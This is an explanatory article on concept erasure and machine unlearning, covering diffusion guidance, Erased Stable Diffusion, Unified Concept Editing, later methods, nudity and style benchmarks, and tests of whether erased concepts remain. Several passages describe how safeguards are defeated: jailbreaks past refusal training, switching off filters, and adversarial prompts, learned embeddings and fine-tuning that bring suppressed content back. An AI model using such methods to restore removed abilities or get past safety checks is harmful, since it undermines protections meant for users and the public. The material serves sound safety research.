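# Concept erasure and unlearning as safety techniques for language and image models

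## What it means to remove an ability from a model

Concept erasure and unlearning are techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces some category of content. Concept erasure applies to image models: developers change the model so that it stops producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content, such as nude figures or the manner of a particular painter. Unlearning is the older and broader term. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, knowledge or skills, and in AI safety it mostly concerns language models and knowledge useful for making weapons. (The phrase "concept erasure" also names a method for deleting one attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal representations, which is a different aim.)

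Developers need to remove abilities from models because they train them on enormous collections of text and pictures from the internet, and the models pick up whatever those collections contain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists copyrighted styles, explicit content and private imagery among the things image models can reproduce as a result.

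### Four places to intervene

A developer can stop an output without changing the model by adding a filter, a program that checks requests before they reach the model or results before the user sees them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter blocking pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still holds the information even if the model doesn't. A filter also works only while it stays attached. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can easily bypass the safety checkers that come with Diffusers, a software library for running image models.

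Training the model to refuse dangerous requests goes a little deeper. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here ones that show it declining such requests. This procedure does not target the underlying knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that carefully worded prompts, or "jailbreaks", can get past safety measures of this sort.

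Concept erasure and unlearning aim to make a model unable to comply with a request, even one that gets past every other safeguard. They do this by changing the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Erased Stable Diffusion is one such method for images, and RMU is one for hazardous knowledge in text. Refusal training also changes the weights, so the boundary between it and these methods is blurry. Bogen and colleagues argue that most "unlearning" methods for generative models have more in common with ordinary alignment training than with actual unlearning.

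Developers can instead use training-data filtering, which removes unwanted material before training starts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 did this. Fan and colleagues describe the approach as costly and significantly damaging to the model's performance.

### How an image model turns noise into a picture

Most of the image models in the erasure literature are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality pictures, and their recipe is fairly simple. Take a training picture $x_0$ and add random noise to it in small steps, 1,000 of them in their experiments, until practically nothing of the picture remains. A formula gives the noisy version at any step $t$ directly:

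$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

$n$ is the random noise, and $a_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. During training, the program picks a picture, a step $t$ and noise $n$ at random, mixes the picture and noise in proportions set by the step, and feeds the mixture to a neural network, which tries to predict $n$. The training penalty is the squared difference between $n$ and the prediction.

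To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a portion of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise. After 1,000 rounds, the result is a new picture.

Stable Diffusion, the model that most erasure research has used, makes two additions to this process. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the denoising on a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computation, and used a decoder to expand the result to full size. They also enabled the network to take in text. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers feed these into the denoising network at every step, so that the words influence each part of the emerging image. Some of the erasure methods in Kim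 and Qi's survey alter the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the whole denoising network, while others leave the weights alone and adjust the generation process.

In practice the text alone steers the picture too weakly, so image generators add a step that strengthens its pull. This is guidance, and the standard version comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly dropped the prompt from some of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program asks the network for both predictions and combines them:

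$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the network's noise prediction, $z_t$ the compressed noisy picture, $c$ the prompt and $\varnothing$ an empty prompt. The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the prompt's effect. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for some number in the compressed picture without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At $\alpha = 3$ the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$. The drawback of strong guidance is that pictures for the same prompt come out more alike.

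The bracketed difference is the part that matters for erasure. If $c$ is "nudity", it is the direction in which that word pushes the picture, and a developer can train the model to move away from it. Erased Stable Diffusion builds its training signal from this difference.

Newer image models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains that in flow matching the network learns a velocity that carries a sample from noise to picture, whereas a diffusion model learns to reverse the adding of noise. Fan and colleagues report that earlier erasure methods often work poorly on these newer models. Part of the reason is that Flux's text encoder represents whole sentences, which makes it harder to calculate which other concepts are unrelated to the erased one and so need protection.

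### How a language model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes these probabilities. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and each block adds its output to the running vector. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the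 way are its activations.

One line of research likens the feed-forward blocks to a key-value memory, in which some weights detect a pattern in the text and others write associated information into the vector. But every block adds to the same running vector, so the final scores sum contributions from across the network. Bogen and colleagues stress that there is no clean way to find and delete one piece of information in a model's parameters, as one would in a database. Unlearning methods therefore tend to be indirect. RMU, for example, disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces.

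### A standard from privacy law

The formal idea of unlearning is older than the worry about weapons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, known as the "right to be forgotten". Machine learning researchers commonly take this to cover models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute that reading. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observed that the only way to remove a person's data completely from many kinds of model was to retrain from scratch without it. This is often too expensive, so much of the early research looked for shortcuts. Ginart, Guan and colleagues found algorithms that made deletion on average over 100 times more efficient for k-means clustering, a simple method of sorting data into groups. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule,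 Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) limited how much of the training process each data point influences, so that less has to be redone when someone asks for deletion. On a large image-classification task, this sped up retraining by a factor of only 1.36, with a small loss of accuracy.

Retraining from scratch also supplies the definition of success. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, state it as follows. Let a training algorithm $A$ produce a model $M$ from a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of the data to lose, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes $M$ and returns a changed model. It succeeds if nobody can tell that model from $A(D_r)$, the model that training without the forget set would have given. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between probabilities. For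 every set of possible resulting models $B$,

$$P[U(M; D_f, D_r) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D_r) \in B] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. When they are small it is approximate: with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result is more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Marino and colleagues add that for large models nobody can afford to measure this closeness directly, so researchers fall back on substitutes such as accuracy scores, or attacks that try to guess whether a given example was in the training data.

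Safety researchers use the same terms more loosely. The forget set is material that a method tries to make the model lose, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and the retain set is material whose handling it tries to leave unchanged, such as general biology. These goals conflict, and damage to permitted abilities is called collateral loss. To manage the conflict, Fan and colleagues look at each training step for the weight change that most improves erasure without worsening the model's handling of other concepts by more than a set tolerance. They set the tolerance above zero because training can otherwise stall when the two goals require opposing changes.

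### Why the standard fits "nudity" and "bioweapons knowledge" badly

The definition starts from a list of data. For one person's records, someone can at least attempt the list, though Bogen and colleagues ask whether it should include photographs in which the person stands in the background. It is much less clear whether a list for "nudity" should include Renaissance paintings, medical illustrations or beach photographs. Bioweapons knowledge is even harder to list, because so much of it is ordinary microbiology. Marino and colleagues note that a concept of this kind may have no explicit representation in the data or in the model. A narrow forget set misses too much, but broadening it removes legitimate knowledge too. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which can be used to derive the formulas of toxic molecules but which few people would want a model to lose entirely.

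Even a perfect list of the data to remove would not guarantee that the ability is gone, because a model can produce things that were not in its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something that looks a lot like him, apparently because people had shared holiday photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, a language model could meet the formal standard exactly and still be dangerous, because it may reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless pieces, or a user may supply the missing pieces in the prompt.

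A model can also fail the privacy standard while meeting the safety goal. A model that produced gibberish whenever anthrax came up would be useless to a weapon-maker, but anyone could tell it apart from a model that had never read about anthrax. In privacy work this is a real defect, since conspicuous forgetting can reveal that somebody's data was in the training set. It may hardly matter for safety, because the safety goal concerns what a person can get the model to do, while the privacy standard concerns the influence of particular data. Barez and colleagues also treat the two uses differently. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, and the control of capabilities a much harder one.

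Bogen and colleagues go further and argue that policymakers should stop hoping for models that can do "everything but X". They compare generative models to personal computers, which nobody can keep from ever being used for fraud without giving up the flexibility that makes them useful. This seems right as an argument against guarantees, but it gives little indication of how much harder a good method could make misuse, which we can only learn by measuring.

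### Removal and suppression

What to measure depends on the difference between removal and suppression. An ability or piece of knowledge has been removed if it is no longer in the model, and suppressed if it is still there but no longer shows in ordinary use. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for eliminating the influence of particular training data, so almost every practical method for generative models counts as suppression by their definition.) Removal and suppression can look identical in a short conversation. Researchers have three kinds of test for telling them apart, and Barez and colleagues cite studies of each kind that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge.

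- **Varied prompts.** Testers ask for the same thing in many forms, including forms that the developers did not anticipate. If the content appears, it was never gone. If it doesn't, the testers may just not have found the right wording. Many evaluations stop at something weaker still, a fixed set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers before and after the procedure.
- **Inspection of the internals.** Researchers look for the knowledge in the activations or the weights, for instance by training a small classifier to read an answer off the activations. This can uncover knowledge that no prompt has brought out. It can also mislead a little, since information that a classifier can extract is not always information that the model can use.
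- **Further training.** Researchers fine-tune the model briefly and watch how fast the ability returns, an effect called relearning. A quick return suggests suppression. But a model that had never met the material would learn something from the new examples as well, so the speed means most next to such a model. Fine-tuning on unrelated material avoids part of this problem, because the new examples do not teach the forbidden content.

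A clear positive result on any of these tests is good evidence that the ability survived. A series of negative results is weaker evidence that it was removed, because those results depend on how hard the testers tried to find it.

How much the distinction matters depends on who holds the weights. A company with a closed model runs it on its own machines and users only send prompts, so suppression plus a filter may be good enough. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. Such a model cannot carry a system-level filter with it, as Bogen and colleagues note, so whoever runs it decides whether to add one. Users can also examine its activations and fine-tune it, so people who want the forbidden ability back can run all three kinds of test. If someone finds a way to undo the suppression, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Some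 closed models fall in between, because their companies let customers fine-tune them.

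## Erasing nudity and artists' styles from Stable Diffusion

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that returned a black image whenever it detected unsafe content, but the model is open-weight and users could switch the filter off. Retraining on filtered data for version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the new model still produced nudity.

In 2023 a group based at Northeastern University published two methods that need much less computation and change the weights of the finished model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, which needs only a few words naming the concept and no pictures. Later that year, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad et al., 2023) showed how to erase many concepts in a single calculation. Much of the later work on image models builds on these two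 methods.

### Reversing the pull of a prompt

Guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the noise prediction. Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model so that, for one chosen concept, this difference points the other way. The reasoning starts from probabilities. If the original model produces a picture $x$ with probability $P(x)$, the edited model should produce it with a probability proportional to

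$$\frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The more clearly a picture shows nudity, the larger the divisor, and the rarer the picture becomes compared with others. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ equals $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The logarithm of the fraction is therefore $\log P(x) - \eta\,[\log P(x \mid c) - \log P(x)]$ plus a constant. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the slope of a log-probability like these, so the same pattern carries over to noise predictions:

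$$\Phi_{\text{new}}(z_t, c) \leftarrow \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The right-hand side, the training target, is the original model's prediction for an empty prompt minus a multiple of the difference the concept makes to that prediction.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. In each step, the trainable copy partly generates a picture from the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for the unfinished picture, one with the prompt and one without. The program combines these predictions into a target and adjusts the trainable copy towards it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one picture each. The model generates all the training material, so nobody has to collect explicit images.

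In the earlier example of guidance, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At a guidance strength of 7.5, which the group used to generate its test pictures, the original model's guided prediction would be 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and the edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. Guidance now moves the picture away from the concept by as much as it used to move it closer. If $\eta$ were zero, the target would be 0.2, and the model would treat "nudity" like an empty prompt.

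The sum assumes that the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2 during training. The target doesn't ensure this, so several later methods add a second training term to hold it there.

### Different layers for styles and for nudity

The same target has quite different effects depending on which weights training can change. The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers, so changing only those mostly alters how the model responds to particular words. The other layers shape a thing whether or not the prompt names it. Gandikota and colleagues compared two pictures of similar cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases.

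"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" removes an artist's style by training only the cross-attention layers, a version called ESD-x. The edited model no longer produces Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him, and other painters' styles stay mostly the same. Training the other layers instead (ESD-u) also removed some of Van Gogh's features from many other artists' styles. Developers want this wider effect when erasing nudity, because a model can produce nude figures from prompts that never mention them.

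Erasing a phrase with ESD-x also partly erases other names for the same thing. The group erased paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

### What the 2023 tests of nudity found

The group measured nudity using I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues had assembled to test Safe Latent Diffusion. That method steers away from unwanted content during generation without changing the model's weights. The prompts cover sex, hate, violence, self-harm and other subjects, and many contain no explicit term. The group then used the program NudeNet to detect exposed body parts in the resulting images.

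Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417, and ESD-u at $\eta = 1$ produced 134, 83 percent fewer than the original. NudeNet, the detector used for these counts, reported male genitalia too often. When the researchers checked those pictures by hand, they found that ESD-u had removed male genitalia completely.

Safe Latent Diffusion outperformed Erased Stable Diffusion in a separate test that combined NudeNet with a stricter classifier, which also flags other disturbing content. For the sexual prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting reduced the share of images classed as inappropriate from 35 percent to 6 percent, while ESD-u reduced it to 16 percent. Erased Stable Diffusion's advantage was that users could not simply switch it off.

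Image quality did not decline at the weakest setting. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. On 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the original model scored 14.50 and the edited model, ESD-u, scored 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that ESD-u may have scored better because COCO contains no nudity. If so, this test is also poorly suited to detecting damage to pictures that resemble the erased material, such as classical nudes.

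Raising $\eta$ removed more nudity but also made the model worse at drawing ordinary objects. At $\eta = 1$, the method removed 83 percent of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures dropped by 7 percent. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88 percent and 14 percent, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92 percent and 34 percent.

### What the tests of artists' styles found

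The group used human raters to test the erasure of styles. They erased the styles of four living or recent artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and of the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, one at a time. Thirteen participants saw five genuine works by an artist next to one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

| Picture shown | Average rating |
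|---|---|
| Genuine work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the original model | 3.21 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation after Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation after ESD-x | 1.12 |

Before erasure, participants found the model's imitations about as convincing as work by a similar human artist. After erasure, they almost never mistook a picture for the artist's own. The score after erasure, 1.12, is far below the score for a similar artist, which suggests that the method does more than remove the model's knowledge of a style. A model that had never seen McKernan's work might still occasionally produce something similar by chance, but ESD-x trains the model to steer away from her style.

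To measure interference, participants also rated imitations of artists other than the one erased. These scored 2.92 with ESD-x, against 3.21 for the original model and 2.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion. The study was small and the margins of error for ESD-x and the original model overlap slightly, so the damage to other artists' styles was modest at most. However, each test erased only one artist, and a company that receives complaints from hundreds would need a different method.

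None of the tests checked whether erased images could be brought back. The group claimed that nobody could get around the erasure, even with access to the model's weights, but later attempts succeeded.

### One equation for many concepts

Unified Concept Editing involves no training. It changes only the cross-attention layers, and it finds the new weights by solving an equation.

A cross-attention layer takes the text encoder's vector for each word, $c$, and multiplies it by each of two matrices. The first product, the key, determines which parts of the picture the word influences. The second, the value, is the information the word contributes there. The method edits both matrices the same way, so we only need to follow one of them, $W$.

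The developer draws up a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. Each erased concept $c_i$ gets a replacement, and $v_i^*$ is what the old matrix produced for that replacement. The new matrix should make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first part penalises the matrix unless it treats every erased concept like its replacement. The second penalises any change in its treatment of the preserved concepts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly. Let $R$ be the sum of $v_i^* c_i^{T}$ over the erased concepts, $S_E$ the sum of $c_i c_i^{T}$ over the same concepts, and $S_P$ the sum of $c_j c_j^{T}$ over the preserved ones. Then

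$$W = \big(R + W^{\text{old}} S_P\big)\big(S_E + S_P\big)^{-1}$$

(The inverse exists only if the listed concepts cover every dimension of the text vectors, so the method adds one artificial preserved concept per dimension.)

A toy example shows how the two parts interact. Suppose that text vectors have two numbers and the layer outputs one. The artist to erase has the vector (1, 0) and the output 3, and the replacement, "art", has the output 1. A second artist, whom the developer wants to keep, has the vector (0, 1) and the output 2. The old weights are then (3, 2), and if we leave out the artificial concepts, the new weights are (1, 2). The first artist now gives the same output as "art", and the second artist's output is unchanged. If the second artist instead had the same vector as the first, and so also gave 3, no weight could meet both requirements. The best compromise for the first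 weight would be 2, halfway between 1 and 3. Real artists fall between these two cases, so the edit interferes most with artists whose names have vectors similar to the erased artist's.

The equation can handle many concepts because each one only adds a term to the sums. The program computes the sums and inverts one matrix in less than a minute. With Erased Stable Diffusion, a developer has to train the model for each concept in turn, and nothing in the training target protects anything else. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing artists one after another this way tended to damage the model.

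They tested the limit of their method on 1,000 artists, erasing some and listing the rest as preserved. The table gives FID and the CLIP score, which is higher when pictures match their prompts better.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

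Erasing up to 100 artists barely affects general image quality, though by 100 the model draws noticeably different pictures than the original would from the same prompt and starting noise. At 500, quality has collapsed. The group's explanation is that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The size of the text vectors may also contribute. Stable Diffusion's have 768 numbers, so a matrix can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly, too few for the 1,000 artists on the two lists.

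Erasing 50 or fewer artists did little damage to the styles of artists on neither the erasure list nor the preservation list, but erasing more than 100 did visibly more. Keeping the damage close to zero required a long preservation list, with at least 500 artists even when only ten were erased.

To erase nudity, Unified Concept Editing replaced it with an empty prompt. This cut the number of pictures that NudeNet flagged by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u in the same test. The gap makes sense because Unified Concept Editing doesn't change the layers that can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. An edit that also erased artists' styles and balanced the sexes in pictures of various professions cut the number of flagged pictures by 58 percent.

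### Why counts of nudity are hard to compare

The 64 percent for ESD-u is surprisingly lower than the 83 percent in the first paper, given that overlapping groups of researchers produced both figures using the same 4,703 prompts and NudeNet. Gandikota and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Such results can depend on how confident NudeNet must be before a body part counts. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied this threshold in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. At a threshold of 0.5, NudeNet detected nudity in 2.36 percent of pictures after Erased Stable Diffusion and in 3.42 percent after Unified Concept Editing. At 0.8, the order reversed, with rates of 0.23 and 0.21 percent. Their counts of exposed body parts also include feet.

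The set of prompts also varies. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on Unified Concept Editing, uses only the 142 I2P prompts that relate to nudity. A benchmark of direct requests can overstate a method's effectiveness. *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods on a wider range of prompts and found that they performed poorly when a prompt described the erased concept without naming it.

A low nudity count can be a sign of failure, because a ruined picture contains no recognisable nudity. Counts are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of image quality and in comparison with other methods in the same experiment.

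### Choosing what takes the concept's place

Three methods from 2023 take different approaches to what the model should draw instead of an erased concept. Erased Stable Diffusion specifies no replacement and pushes the model away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing replaces every artist with "art" and nudity with an empty prompt. Concept Ablation maps the concept to a more general one, such as "grumpy cat" to "cat".

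Bui and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They picked 25 objects in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and had the model draw each one 500 times before and after an erasure. They used a classifier to check whether the object was still recognisable. The damage was mostly limited to related objects. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but didn't affect vehicles. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the model had drawn poorly to begin with and drew even worse whatever the researchers erased.

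They then erased the same object with seven different replacements. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, because the model kept drawing nearly the same thing. Unrelated objects did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense because turning one spaniel into another requires a smaller change to the weights than turning it into nothing in particular.

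Adaptive Guided Erasure automates the choice of replacement. During training, it keeps searching for the concept, or mixture of concepts, that the erasure is currently disturbing most, which favours close relatives of the erased concept. The replacement must also be far from the erased concept in the model's output, which rules out synonyms. Training then moves the erased concept towards the replacement while holding the replacement in place. For nudity, the search chose "model", "drawing" and "toy" at different points in training.

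One test erased five kinds of object and tried to keep five others. A picture counted as recognisable if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The objects meant to be kept were recognisable in 97.6 percent of the original model's pictures of them. This fell to 56.1 percent with Erased Stable Diffusion and 49.5 percent with Unified Concept Editing, but only to 95.6 percent with the adaptive method. Unified Concept Editing erased its targets perfectly, while the adaptive method left them recognisable in 4.3 percent of pictures. For nudity, the adaptive method had the lowest rate of the methods compared, 1.53 percent at the 0.5 threshold.

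### Erasing dozens of concepts together

A real list of forbidden content would mix people, objects and sexual material. Tu, Li and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (AAAI 2026). They noticed that as more celebrities are erased from a model, it also gets worse at drawing people in general.

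They therefore group the concepts under parents, such as "person" or "bird", and train one small set of extra weights for each group instead of one for each concept. They restrict these weights to directions at right angles to those the model uses for the parent, so that erasing thirty celebrities should leave "person" unchanged. The table shows how often classifiers still recognised the erased celebrities and those meant to be kept, along with NudeNet's detections in images generated from the I2P prompts.

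| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 0.5% | 59 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 9.9% | 73.6% | 163 |
| Tu and colleagues | 7.5% | 83.4% | 121 |

ESD-u has the fewest detections of the three because it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer draw the celebrities it was supposed to keep. Another early method, Forget-Me-Not, scored zero for nudity, but its images were unusable noise, with an FID above 400.

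Other recent work tries to make smaller or better-targeted changes. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that methods like Unified Concept Editing are wrong to add a correction to the weights, and that an edit should instead change the directions of individual neurons, because those directions carry the meaning. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues found that each concept depends on a few critical denoising steps, and they concentrate the erasure on those steps. They report an FID of 6.74, compared with a previous figure of 9.51.

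### Erasing through sparse features

The methods described so far identify a concept by its name. Newer methods look for it in the model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. If one feature responds to dogs and little else, a developer could in principle suppress dogs by turning that feature down, without affecting related concepts.

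*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes several such methods. SAeUron suppresses the features associated with a concept. SAEmnesia trains the autoencoder with supervision to concentrate a concept's response in fewer places, and SAEParate trains it to keep different concepts further apart.

This approach assumes that a feature which detects a concept can also control it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on objects. The features reliably showed whether and where a concept was present, but turning them up or down often produced activations unlike any the model normally computes, and the images had severe visual flaws. Using the features only for detection, and then replacing what they flagged, gave much cleaner results.

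*PEAK* (2026) also avoids using the features to control generation. It finds the features associated with the unwanted concept, then fine-tunes the image model itself so that those features stop activating while the others respond as before. Changing the weights matters for an open-weight model because a user could simply leave out a separate component.

### Newer image models

Much of this work relies on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, but the newer transformer-based models have no separate layers of that kind. Flux has separate weights for text and images in part of the network but mixes the two in a shared attention step. Flux's text encoder also makes erasure harder. Fan and colleagues found that the three words with vectors closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl", so they had a language model suggest unrelated concepts to protect.

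Z-Image processes the words of the prompt and the patches of the picture as one sequence, with the same weights for both. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Z-Erase* that using ordinary fine-tuning to erase a concept from this model reduces its pictures to noise, because any change to how it processes a word also changes how it processes the picture. They instead add a small correction to the weights that applies only to the words. They use the same training target as Erased Stable Diffusion, with velocities in place of noise predictions. They also add a penalty on attention from the picture to the forbidden word, and a preservation term to keep the predictions for unrelated prompts and the empty prompt from changing.

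The evaluation used the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) dataset and the nudity detector NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. The older methods also needed the words-only correction to work at all.

| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
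| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

Unified Concept Editing leaves the fewest detections, but its images are much worse and no longer match their prompts well. Z-Erase leaves almost as few with hardly any loss of quality, largely because of its preservation term. Removing that term lowered detections to 148 but raised FID to 30.04. About a quarter of the original detections still remain, even with ordinary prompts that were not written to defeat the erasure.

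## Tests of whether erased images are gone

An erased model may still be able to draw dogs even if it produces a landscape when asked for one. An unedited model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters, so the landscape only shows that the word "dog" no longer leads to a dog. To address this problem, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven erasure methods with several independent tests. Two of the researchers, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also developed Erased Stable Diffusion.

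### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what erasure does. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still generate it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept under any conditions.

Bayes' rule helps to separate the two. The probability that a model produces a picture $x$ for a prompt $c$ is proportional to a product:

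$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of the picture without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how well the picture fits the prompt. Guidance gives extra weight to $P(c \mid x)$. Avoidance interferes with $P(c \mid x)$, while destruction leaves guidance intact and lowers $P(x)$ for every picture that shows the concept.

Suppose one in a thousand of the pictures a model makes without a prompt contains a church. After erasure by avoidance, the share is still one in a thousand, but putting the word "church" in the prompt no longer raises it. After erasure by destruction, the share might be one in a million. The word still steers the model towards churches, but the model can now hardly produce any, so it draws something similar, perhaps a castle.

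The accounts therefore predict different results. If the edit only makes the model avoid churches, they should come back whenever something other than the word prompts the model to draw them, such as an unusual input or half of a picture of a church. The pictures that replace them should also vary a lot, because they are close to what the model draws with no prompt. If the edit has destroyed the concept, no input should bring churches back, and the replacement should be much the same each time. Destroying the concept should also do more damage to related ones, since a model that can't draw churches will probably draw castles badly.

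Avoidance is a kind of suppression. Destruction is closer to removal, although the model can still produce the erased images with low probability. Erased Stable Diffusion's design suggests avoidance, because its training target only covers prompts that name the concept.

### Searching for an input that still works

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten objects (among them a church, a parachute and a golf ball) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing, Lu and colleagues tested four other methods:

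- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse, making pictures of the concept less likely.
- **Task Vector** fine-tunes the model to produce more of the concept, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.
- **RECE** repeats a closed-form edit like that of Unified Concept Editing, each time targeting inputs that would still regenerate the concept.
- **STEREO** uses adversarial training: it searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

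Published attacks on erased models mostly search for an unusual input that still produces the concept. Lu and colleagues used two such searches as tests. One fits a new "word", which is a list of numbers, to example pictures, and the other looks for an adversarial prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, for these searches and for two tests described below. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

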